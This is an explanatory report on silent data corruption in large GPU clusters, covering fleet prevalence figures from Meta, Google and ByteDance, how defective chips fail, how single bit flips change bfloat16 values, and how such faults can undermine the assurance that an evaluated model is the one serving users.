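# Silent data corruption in large AI clusters and proof that the evaluated model is the one running

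## What is silent data corruption, and where can it enter the life of a model?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong value with no error message, crash or log entry. For example, a processor may multiply two numbers incorrectly, and the software then uses the result as if it were right. The fault is rare on any single chip, but developers train and run large AI models on clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips built for neural network arithmetic), where operators see it regularly.

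Silent data corruption matters for AI safety because it can change a model after it has been evaluated. Before release, a developer or an outside body tests a model, for instance by asking it thousands of questions and recording how often it helps with something dangerous. The results apply only to the numbers that made up the model during testing and the program that ran them, so anyone who relies on the results later assumes that users are still getting the same model. A hardware fault could make that assumption false by accident, or an operator could do so deliberately by running something else.

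### Errors without an alarm

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from Facebook's data centres. A program for decompressing files first computed each file's size and skipped any file whose size came out as zero. Files went missing, and engineers eventually traced the loss to a single core of one processor, which returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>, and the machine's logs showed no errors.

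The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, distinguishes four outcomes of a hardware fault, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A fault is benign if the program's output stays the same. It is corrected if the hardware detects and repairs the damage. It is a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware detects the damage but cannot repair it. It is SDC if the output is wrong and nothing has detected the error. A detected error, like a crash, delays work, but somebody learns of it at once.

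Silent corruption can later cause a visible failure. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one incident, a GPU silently corrupted an operation that sorted data into groups, and the program crashed a few lines later because two quantities no longer matched. The code at the crash site was correct, so the error message misled engineers about the cause.

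SDC can come from a soft error or a defective device. A soft error is a one-off bit change on healthy hardware, for example from a cosmic ray. A defective device has a lasting physical fault that corrupts some of its computations, often very few. Dixit and colleagues found that the failures they studied were repeatable and belonged to particular chips. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, likewise found that every SDC they detected in ByteDance's training jobs came from a GPU with a permanent fault. A permanent fault can still cause errors only occasionally. When they ran the same small training program 50 times on one GPU already known to be faulty, only one run went wrong.

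Hardware usually protects memory with error-correcting code (ECC), a few extra bits stored alongside the data. The common kind can repair one changed bit and detect two, in which case it halts the program. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists three kinds of error that get past ECC: three or more changed bits, errors on unprotected paths between components, and errors in the computation itself. Computation errors matter most here. If a multiplier returns the wrong product, the memory stores that product with extra bits that match it, so ECC detects no error.

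### From training run to user

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training (billions of them, in a large model), and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights by repeating one step many times. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training program measures how wrong they are. The program then works backwards from the error to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

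Large runs split this work. In data-parallel training, each machine (or group of machines) holds a complete copy of the model and takes a different share of the text. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, an account from the AI company Adept, reduce the process to three equations. In slightly simplified form, with w for the weights and i for the machine:

1. g<sub>i</sub> = f(data<sub>i</sub>, w): each machine computes its own gradient.
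2. G = g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>: the machines add their gradients together over the network.
3. w<sub>new</sub> = u(w, G): each machine makes the same update to its own copy.

Which machines end up with wrong weights depends on where the fault occurs. An error in one machine's gradient enters the sum of all the gradients, so every machine applies the same wrong update, and comparing their copies of the weights doesn't reveal it. If the error occurs when one machine applies the update, that machine's copy differs from the rest and a comparison catches it. Elsen and colleagues also saw a case where a third of the machines had one set of weights and two thirds had another. The likely explanation was that a value changed while the machines were passing finished sums around a ring, so every machine further along received the bad value.

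The machines periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually the rest of the training state, so that they can resume after a failure. Zheng and colleagues point out that a job with a silent fault may keep producing invalid checkpoints. Eventually the developer picks one checkpoint to release, and several more people and machines then handle it.

| Stage | What happens | What a fault there leaves behind |
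|---|---|---|
| Training | Accelerators compute gradients and update the weights | Wrong weights, on which later steps build |
| Checkpoint | Machines write the weights to storage | A wrong file |
| Evaluation | Testers load the weights and score the model's answers | A wrong score, from a file that may be sound |
| Conversion | Engineers rewrite the weights in the format used for serving | A wrong new file |
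| Copying | The file travels to other data centres | A wrong copy in one place |
| Loading | A server reads the file into its accelerators' memory | Wrong weights on one server until it reloads them |
| Serving | The model answers users | Wrong answers, from weights that may be sound |

A popular model's requests are shared among many serving replicas, which are identical copies of the model, each on its own hardware. The last two rows apply to each replica separately, so one can be faulty while all the others are fine.

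Conversion is an awkward stage because it changes bits on purpose. Operators often quantise a model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and time, so the file changes even when nothing has gone wrong. If the testers used the original file, then strictly speaking they did not test the version that users get. The difference can affect performance. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites cases in which the same openly published model performed differently at different providers, consistent with differences in quantisation, serving software and the templates that wrap a user's prompt.

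### Wrong weights and wrong arithmetic

The table covers two different situations. In one, the stored weights are wrong. The error persists, spreads with every copy of the file and affects every replica that loads it. This situation is also easier to check, since anyone with a good copy can compare the two files, most easily by their cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the files).

In the other situation, the weights are correct, but a faulty chip sometimes miscalculates with them. The weight file therefore passes any comparison. Lei and colleagues took one matrix multiplication that had gone wrong on a faulty GPU and repeated it about 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10<sup>20</sup>, but the GPU occasionally returned something near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. When a chip like this serves a model, it can give wrong results to any user whose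 request it handles, and Meta warns that at its scale one persistent fault can affect thousands of users.

When hardware miscalculates an update during training, the error goes into the model's weights, and the run never produces a clean copy to compare them against. Damage from before the evaluation doesn't invalidate the findings, because the testers examined the damaged model, however much it differs from the one the developer meant to make. But if the model changes after the evaluation, or a miscalculation occurs during it, the findings may not describe the model in use.

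### What one flipped bit does

How much harm a changed bit does depends on which bit it is. Much AI hardware works in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Reading the exponent bits as a whole number E and the fraction bits as a whole number F, an ordinary value is

± 2<sup>E − 127</sup> × (1 + F/128).

Number the exponent bits from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Bit j contributes 2<sup>j</sup> to E, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2<sup>j</sup>, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give this rule, which holds as long as both values are finite. (An exponent of all ones is reserved for infinity and for "not a number", the marker for an undefined result.)

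Take 2<sup>−6</sup>, or 0.015625, a plausible size for a weight. Here E is 121, in binary 01111001, and F is 0.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Exponent bit 7 (0 to 1) | 2<sup>122</sup>, about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Exponent bit 6 (1 to 0) | 2<sup>−70</sup>, about 8 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |
| Exponent bit 2 (0 to 1) | 0.25 |
| Exponent bit 0 (1 to 0) | 0.0078 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0234 |
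| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575, a change of under 1% |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |

Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit always makes the number far larger. This is consistent with experiments in which Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications while training a small language model. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the model.

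Faults typically do more than flip a single bit, which is mainly a teaching example. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that about half of the corrupted values became zero. Among the ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and exponent bits were the least likely to change.

### Why two healthy machines can disagree

A difference between two machines' results doesn't prove that one of them is faulty. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total.

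Hardware that is working correctly can give different sums for the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a format whose neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the sum rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1.0 again. More precise formats reduce the problem but don't remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has an example in which (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1.

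A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, how many chips share the work and how many requests the server handles together. The order affects the total, though usually only by a tiny amount. But a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most likely token to avoid random sampling. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups.

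Engineers can remove this noise by fixing the order of operations. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs with Nvidia's standard library, but all seven did with a fixed order and instructions that round identically on every chip. Such computation is bitwise deterministic, meaning that on healthy hardware the same input always gives exactly the same bits. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, relied on this property to study faulty machines at a cloud provider. With the order of operations fixed, all 15 of their healthy machines agreed exactly, so they could attribute any deviation on a suspect machine to its hardware.

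### Accident and substitution

Nobody chooses which value an accidental fault changes, nobody is hiding the fault, and the operator wants to find it as much as anyone. Substitution means that the operator runs a different model from the one evaluated, and it can happen when every chip is working correctly. The operator might do this to save money, since a smaller or more heavily quantised model costs less to run, or to offer behaviour that the evaluation would have ruled out.

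Accidental corruption and deliberate substitution require different evidence. A hardware test that the operator runs and reports can reveal accidental corruption, but it is of little use if the operator would lie about the result. Attestation, a hardware-signed record of the code and data a machine loaded, is meant to detect substitution. It doesn't rule out corruption, because a chip that loaded the right weights can still multiply them incorrectly.

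Evaluators, operators and users want different assurances. An evaluator wants to know that the scores came from hardware that computed correctly and that the tested weights are the ones now in service, with any later conversion accounted for. An operator wants to know which of many thousands of chips are miscalculating and whether every replica holds the same intact weights. An honest operator may also want to prove to outsiders that the replicas do, without handing over the weights. A user can usually examine only the answers, and would want to know, without relying on the operator's word, that they came from the evaluated model and were computed correctly.

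## How often do large fleets report silent corruption?

Operators who test their fleets report that between one in a few thousand and one in a thousand processors are defective. In AI training, the published counts work out to about one SDC incident every one to two weeks for a job on 10,000 GPUs.

Prevalence is the share of devices in a fleet that are defective, which an operator estimates by testing the whole fleet. The incident rate is the number of corruptions noticed per hour of computing. A fleet can have many defective devices and few recorded incidents, either because the defects rarely cause errors or because nobody checks the results.

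### Counts from ordinary servers

The earliest large count came from Facebook, now Meta, whose engineers began investigating SDC in 2018. By 2021, after more than 18 months of monitoring, Dixit and colleagues had run a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers). One of these CPUs had caused the missing files in the decompression case, which Meta appears to have described later as missing rows in a data-processing application. The counts imply about one defective CPU per thousand machines, but they are so approximate that the rate could be a few times higher or lower.

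Most earlier research dealt with soft errors, and fault injection studies had put silent errors in CPUs at around one in a million. Dixit and colleagues found them to be orders of magnitude more common. They also noted that some chips pass the factory's tests and fail only after weeks or months of use, so a buyer can't count the faulty chips just once, on delivery.

Most system software relies on the assumption that a broken processor stops working. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described processors at Google that kept running but made occasional computational errors, which manufacturing tests had not caught. After warnings from Google and Meta, Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reported that the problem affects one machine in 1,000. Ira Leventhal of Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, told the magazine that nobody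 thinks the phenomenon is new. Leventhal thinks it has become noticeable because a single training run can now involve tens of thousands of servers.

Alibaba's 2023 count is lower, at 361 defective CPUs per million (about one in 2,800), according to Vijay N's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

In 2025 Meta reported about one fault per thousand devices on more recent hardware, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. It linked the higher rate to the denser circuits in accelerators. Meta didn't say how many devices the figure covers or over what period, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have about 16 defective ones, compared with about six at Alibaba's CPU rate.

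### Counts from AI training

Meta also published a tally of failures from training Llama 3 405B, its largest language model of 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' main memory and only six to silent data corruption. The tally covers only interruptions, so it would leave out any corrupted value that entered the weights without stopping the run.

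In its report on the first Gemini models, Google estimated that SDC events occurred once every one to two weeks, which Zheng and colleagues cite as a sign of how common the problem is. The estimate covers training on clusters of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and can't be converted into a rate per chip without knowing how many chips were running. Google's later report on Gemini 2.5 describes how the company confirms suspected cases. According to Lei and colleagues, the training system reruns a computation when its results look numerically suspicious. The rerun matters for counting because suspicious results can also come from the data or the model, and rerunning helps separate those cases from hardware faults.

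The most detailed count comes from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues ran AEGIS, a system that checks computations during training, on production jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure, such as an undefined value in the loss (the measure of the model's error), while the other 15 had no visible symptoms.

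ByteDance engineers use a separate diagnostic system after something suspicious has happened. It had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper in 2026. They don't give the size of the fleet, so the count is of little use for estimating prevalence. Adding it to the 13 from AEGIS could count some devices twice, since both teams worked on ByteDance's training clusters.

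Zheng and colleagues also mention 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months. This number is much larger, but they don't say how many were SDC. They use similar wording for any job that keeps running but behaves wrongly, which software bugs can also cause.

### The rates on one scale

The Llama 3 and ByteDance figures can be compared by GPU-hours per incident. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days, or about 21.2 million GPU-hours, with six incidents, which is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance had 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs, which uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, would average one incident about every eight days. A single GPU running continuously would average one about every 220 years.

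| What the operator counted | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Interval for a 10,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions attributed to SDC | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| ByteDance, all incidents AEGIS found | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| ByteDance, first half of the deployment | 13 | 1.3 million | 6 days |
| ByteDance, second half | 5 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| ByteDance, incidents visible as failures | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days |

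(The rows for the two halves assume that each had half of the GPU-hours.)

Google's interval of one to two weeks is in the same range, and would match ByteDance's overall rate if the job ran on roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chips.

All of these counts are small, so chance could account for much of the difference between them. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for Meta's six incidents in 21.2 million GPU-hours runs from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.7 million GPU-hours. For ByteDance's 18, it runs from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million. The two ranges overlap, so the figures don't show that ByteDance's hardware was worse than Meta's. The real uncertainty is wider, because 13 GPUs produced all 18 of ByteDance's incidents, which means the incidents were not independent.

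The same caution applies to the fall from 13 incidents to five. Lei and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the removal of faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them. But even if the rate had stayed constant, 18 incidents would split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in ten. Removing faulty GPUs also may not keep the rate low, because other GPUs can develop faults later. Among the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues traced, 40% of the faults first appeared about a year after the GPU entered service.

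### Why the counts are hard to compare

The operators had already removed some bad devices before they started counting. ByteDance stress-tests every GPU before it joins a training cluster, so the 13 defective GPUs that AEGIS found had all passed those tests. In the cases that Zheng and colleagues traced, tests before deployment caught 25% of the defective GPUs. A count that starts after such tests leaves out that quarter, and including it would raise the number of defective devices by a third. Meta's figure of one per thousand could refer to devices before or after screening, which could explain part of any gap between it and another operator's figure.

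Detection is also incomplete, to a degree that depends on the operator. ByteDance applied one of AEGIS's two methods to only a sample of computations to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. AEGIS also didn't cover every part of the model, and other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part AEGIS didn't cover. Lei and colleagues accept that there may be others. One GPU set off six warnings in a month, but no offline test could reproduce a fault in it. Lei and colleagues left those warnings out of the 18 confirmed incidents, but another operator might have withdrawn the GPU and counted it as defective.

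Operators can also count too many SDCs if they attribute every mismatch between computations that should agree to hardware. AEGIS once flagged such a mismatch that was caused by a bug in ByteDance's training software, which wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

A search that finds 18 incidents establishes that there were at least 18, but doesn't set an upper limit. *Computer Architecture Today*, a blog on processor design, is too pessimistic about the operators' counts when it calls measuring the SDC rate a contradiction in terms and asks "how to measure the silence?" The blog also points out that SDC has several causes whose shares change over time and from place to place, so one operator's rate may not apply to another's fleet, or even to its own fleet a year later.

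Counting incidents also differs from counting defective devices, because one defective GPU can cause many incidents before somebody removes it. Lei and colleagues found that the time between repeated errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days. An operator who withdraws a GPU after its first error will therefore record fewer incidents than one who waits, even with identical hardware. Counting machines instead of devices changes the rate again. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, about one in 125 machines with eight GPUs contains a defective one.

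Estimating prevalence from ByteDance's incident count requires an assumption about how many different GPUs did the work. If the same 10,000 GPUs had run all 35 million GPU-hours, the deployment would have lasted about 146 days and 13 of them would have been faulty, or 1.3 per thousand, which is close to Meta's figure. If the work had moved around among 40,000 GPUs, the rate would be about 0.3 per thousand, close to Alibaba's. ByteDance hasn't published the number of GPUs it used, so its incident count can't confirm either figure.

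The biggest problem with comparing the two counts is that the Llama 3 tally covers interruptions, while AEGIS checked for errors whether or not the job stopped. Comparing Meta's six incidents with ByteDance's 18 makes ByteDance's rate look nearly twice as high. If Meta's six were all failures that would have been visible without a tool like AEGIS, the fairer comparison is with ByteDance's three visible incidents, which makes Llama 3's rate more than three times ByteDance's. Llama 3's real total would then also be well above six. ByteDance had five silent incidents for every visible one, and the same ratio at Meta would imply about 30 more unrecorded incidents. That number is speculative, since it rests on three visible cases at a different company.

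### The industry's white paper, and machines that serve users

In 2023 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Arm, AMD, Nvidia and Intel began defining common tests and measures for SDC through the Open Compute Project. Parthasarathy (2024) announced the project's SDC group in *Computing's Hidden Menace*. Common measures would remove several of the problems above if operators then published their results using them.

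The project has since issued a white paper on SDC in AI, with authors from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* summarises it. The white paper says that SDC is increasing and lists reasons to expect this: smaller transistors, chips that run closer to their voltage and timing limits, larger swings in power demand, and wear under heavy AI workloads. It treats SDC as an unsolved problem and has a section on open research questions. The summary gives no rates to compare with Meta's or ByteDance's. It also promotes chip monitors from proteanTecs, which has a commercial interest in the problem being serious.

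The Llama 3, Gemini and ByteDance figures all come from training. For serving, the white paper's summary and Meta both describe the possible harm without saying how often it happens. Meta says automatic detectors can catch large errors in a model's output, while smaller ones take extensive debugging. The search can occupy hundreds of engineers, and the affected cluster can't safely serve users until they find the faulty machine.

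As a rough estimate, if one accelerator in a thousand is defective and each serving replica uses eight, about eight replicas in every 1,000 would include a defective device. At Alibaba's CPU rate, about three would. The number of wrong answers those replicas would give is much less certain, because defective devices differ enormously in how often they fail. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs, some went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

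## What goes wrong inside a defective chip?

A defective chip usually has a small physical flaw that produces wrong results only some of the time. Whether an error occurs can depend on the operation, the numbers involved, and the chip's voltage, temperature and clock speed at that moment.

Much of the evidence comes from the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues collected from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

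### Stuck wires and slow signals

A processor calculates by sending electrical signals, each standing for a 0 or a 1, through chains of tiny switches called logic gates. A clock ticks more than a billion times a second, and at each tick the chip stores whatever values have reached the ends of the chains.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) describes two ways a lasting flaw can upset this process. In a stuck-at fault, one point in the circuit always carries the same value, either 0 or 1, whatever the input. In a small-delay fault, a worn or weak component passes on the right signal too slowly, so the clock ticks before it arrives and the chip stores a wrong value.

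Semiconductor Engineering explains that a small delay does no harm on a short chain of logic gates, where the signal has time to spare, but can cause an error on a long one. Lowering the voltage slows the signals, and raising the clock speed gives them less time, so the same chip may work at one setting and fail at another, even though both are within its specifications.

Small-delay faults are also harder to find in the factory. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *Special Session* that recent studies strongly link these faults to SDC. They also simulated tests of a floating-point unit, the circuit that does arithmetic on fractional numbers. The tests missed 430 of about 72,000 possible stuck-at faults, but 2,658 of about 68,000 possible delay faults.

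### Ageing or faulty manufacture

At ByteDance, 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% at around one year. For 23 GPUs, that would be roughly six, six, two and nine. After a GPU started making errors, its error rate typically rose.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is ageing rather than faulty manufacture. The GPU vendor's analysis pointed to resistance drift, in which repeated heavy computation stresses the circuits electrically and gradually changes their resistance. Higher resistance slows a signal, so drift could cause small-delay faults.

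Google's engineers blame manufacturing for silent data corruption (SDC). *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) attributes SDC to chips whose manufacturing defects got past the factory's tests. Some of these chips make errors from the start. Others have a flaw that gets worse in use and causes an early-life failure. Mitra and colleagues don't expect end-of-life ageing to cause early-life failures, because these usually happen long before a chip reaches its expected lifetime.

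Google sent some of its defective chips back to their vendors for analysis. Of these, 29% failed tests they had previously passed, which is the sign of an early-life failure. Another 28% had defects that the vendors' existing tests didn't cover. The vendors could find nothing wrong with 36%, and the other 7% were damaged on the way. These shares may not hold for defective chips in general, because Google returned fewer than 10% of its defective chips and chose the ones that looked most worth studying.

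The two explanations overlap, because a weak spot left by manufacturing could fail after a year of heavy use. ByteDance's dates can't show which explanation is right, because they also record when somebody first noticed an error, and a GPU that rarely fails could have been defective since delivery. The rising error rates are better evidence that damage builds up in use, but they would fit early-life failures too.

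### Which operations and number formats fail

A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a kernel. Four of the 23 GPUs first showed an error in matrix multiplication, four in layers that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and three in attention, which lets a language model relate the words of a text to each other. The other 12 first showed an error in six other kinds of kernel, two GPUs for each kind, including kernels that average or rescale numbers.

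Zheng and colleagues then used six number formats to test four GPUs that had made errors in matrix multiplication. Calculations in some formats run on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, and those in others run on its tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices.

| Format | Circuit | GPUs that gave wrong results (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | General-purpose | 3 |
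| 64-bit floating point | General-purpose | 3 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | Tensor core | 2 |
| 8-bit integers | Tensor core | 2 |
| bfloat16 | Tensor core | 0 |
| 16-bit floating point | Tensor core | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors that can fail. This could account for the 32-bit and 64-bit failures, but it doesn't explain why two GPUs failed with 8-bit integers and passed with both 16-bit formats. Four GPUs are too few to rank the formats by risk. A pass isn't conclusive either, because a rare error may not have occurred during the test.

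Another ByteDance GPU did fail in bfloat16. Lei and colleagues examined a matrix multiplication on it that produced a 768 by 2,048 grid of numbers. The errors recurred at regular intervals, mostly in runs of four neighbouring numbers. The team added an instruction to record which part of the chip had produced each wrong number, and it was always execution unit 94. Given the same inputs, that unit's matrix circuit made errors while its ordinary arithmetic circuit gave correct results.

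The regular spacing makes sense because a GPU divides work into equal groups, so a broken circuit can affect the same position in successive groups. Tung and colleagues found similar patterns when they simulated defects, with errors repeating every 2, 4, 8 or 16 outputs, depending on the circuit and the format.

### Why a defective chip is usually right

A wire stuck at 0 does no harm when the correct signal is 0. Even when the signal is wrong, later steps may discard it before it affects the result. A permanent flaw can look intermittent because it causes an error only when the input activates the faulty part and the conditions are right.

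Zheng and colleagues tested three defective GPUs on matrices with values in different ranges. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs made errors in every range, while the third made them only in certain ranges. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, whereas another was wrong less than 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues also found that errors depended on the values. When they scaled the inputs to a faulty multiplication up and down, errors appeared in some ranges and never in others.

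Identical inputs don't always produce an error either. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, the GPUs' error rates ranged from 100% down to 10<sup>−6</sup>%. Mitra and colleagues explain that the chip's internal state, voltage, clock speed and temperature can differ from one run to the next. In Google's fleet, the median accelerator already known to be defective produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked training. A short test could miss errors this rare, but they are still far more frequent than soft errors.

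Lei and colleagues repeated the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times and got only three distinct wrong results, which suggests a fixed flaw that can disturb this calculation in only a few ways. They estimate the error rate at 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. This rate is presumably per output number, because at that rate per multiplication, 920,000 repeats would almost certainly have produced no errors.

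The size of the errors also varies between chips. On one of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs, the errors in 32-bit multiplication stayed below 10<sup>−3</sup>, small enough for later rounding to hide, but on another they were on the order of 10,000.

### What corrupted values look like

Training programs commonly check for infinities and "not a number" values, because a healthy run should not produce them. Tung and colleagues measured how often hardware defects lead to such values.

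Researchers simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, including only two of its many processing blocks to keep the work manageable. They ran 63 small test programs, each performing one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. In every run they fixed a single point in the circuit at 0 or 1, then compared the memory contents with those from a fault-free run. The experiment took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 28,000 runs ended in a detected error or a hang, and about 25,000 ended in silent corruption, producing 600 million wrong values in total.

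| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

Infinity and "not a number" are rare because both require every exponent bit to be 1. For 2<sup>−6</sup>, whose exponent bits are 01111001, a fault would have to flip exactly the three 0s. A number between 1 and 2 needs only its top exponent bit flipped, but in the simulation exponent bits were the least likely to change. Most wrong values are therefore ordinary numbers, and a program can't detect that a 0 or a 0.25 is wrong without the correct answer to compare it with.

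The 1% figure is a share of wrong values, not of defective chips. One fault can produce many wrong values, so these checks may catch more than 1% of defective chips. Faults in the control circuits, which schedule the GPU's work, often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output. A single infinity among thousands of wrong values is enough to trigger a check. Angione and colleagues add that "not a number" spreads, because any further arithmetic on it gives the same result. Even so, most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found triggered no such check.

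The set-up may partly explain the large share of zeros. The output memory had been filled with zeros beforehand, and control faults often stopped a calculation from happening, so the zeros remained. On a GPU in use, the same memory might hold an older result, and a skipped calculation would then leave a plausible but outdated number.

Another limitation is that Tung and colleagues simulated only stuck-at faults. They argue that delay faults would leave similar patterns because the errors travel through the same circuits. But Mitra and colleagues, writing about factory tests, call the stuck-at model "grossly inaccurate" as a description of real defects. The exact percentages could therefore be quite different on real hardware. Individual chips certainly differ from these percentages. For example, infinity was one of only three wrong results on the GPU that Lei and colleagues replayed.

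### A memory error that ECC missed

Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a GPU's main memory. The training program saved a 32-bit number while the model was making its predictions and read it back later in the same step to compute the gradient. By then, one bit had changed. ECC should have corrected it, but reported no error. They suspect that the ECC itself had failed.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, say that ECC protected the memory in their cases and that memory was not a source of SDC. Both reports can be true, since Zheng and colleagues describe only their own cases. But they don't explain how they ruled memory out. If they relied on ECC error counts, the evidence is weak, because those counts would not have shown the memory fault that Lei and colleagues found. Memory faults seem to be a small minority of the known cases (one of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues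 describe individually), but an operator can't assume that ECC stops all of them.

### Normal readings and disappearing faults

Zheng and colleagues compared their defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in clock speeds, temperature limits, hardware error reports or status registers. The number of memory errors that ECC recorded was also unrelated to the corruption. None of these readings tests whether an answer is right, and a multiplier that returns the wrong product can use about as much power and time as one that returns the right product. The exception is the GPU that took 50 times as long in 64-bit arithmetic, which anyone timing the calculation would have noticed.

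Temperature can contribute to a failure even when the temperature reading is normal. Mitra and colleagues discuss marginal defects, which cause failures at some combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed within the chip's permitted range but not at others.

Adding code to diagnose a fault can hide the fault or change the errors it produces. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results on their defective GPUs, the error rates of two of them fell and new "not a number" values appeared, probably because the extra code changed the timing and order of the work inside the chip. If a fault depends on a signal arriving slightly late, a small change in timing may hide it or expose a different one.

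Restarting the machine can have a similar effect. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in a GPU, Lei and colleagues rebooted the machine, and the GPU then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. They don't say why the reboot helped, but it may have cleared some internal state or moved the program's data to different memory cells.

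Disappearing faults also help explain why vendors found nothing wrong with 36% of the chips Google returned. Vendors often can't run a customer's full workload, so they repeat their own tests, and a defective chip can pass those. Some of the returned chips may have been healthy, because when a system of several chips fails, Google sometimes can't tell which chip is at fault and sends back the whole set.

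## What does corruption do to a model in training?

Most wrong values do no visible harm to a model in training. A few stop the run or make the model's error jump, and others permanently change the weights while the error looks normal. The outcome depends on the size of the wrong value, where in the calculation it arises, how often the fault recurs and how stable the training already was.

### From one wrong value to every copy of the weights

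Suppose 1,000 machines train a model together, and the correct gradient for one weight is 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.00098, on all of them. On one machine, a fault flips exponent bit 3 from 0 to 1, which multiplies the value by 256 and makes it 0.25. The machines average their gradients and get about 0.00123, so every machine updates the weight as if its gradient were a quarter larger than the correct value. Tyagi and colleagues describe this effect as dilution, because averaging over N GPUs divides one GPU's error by N.

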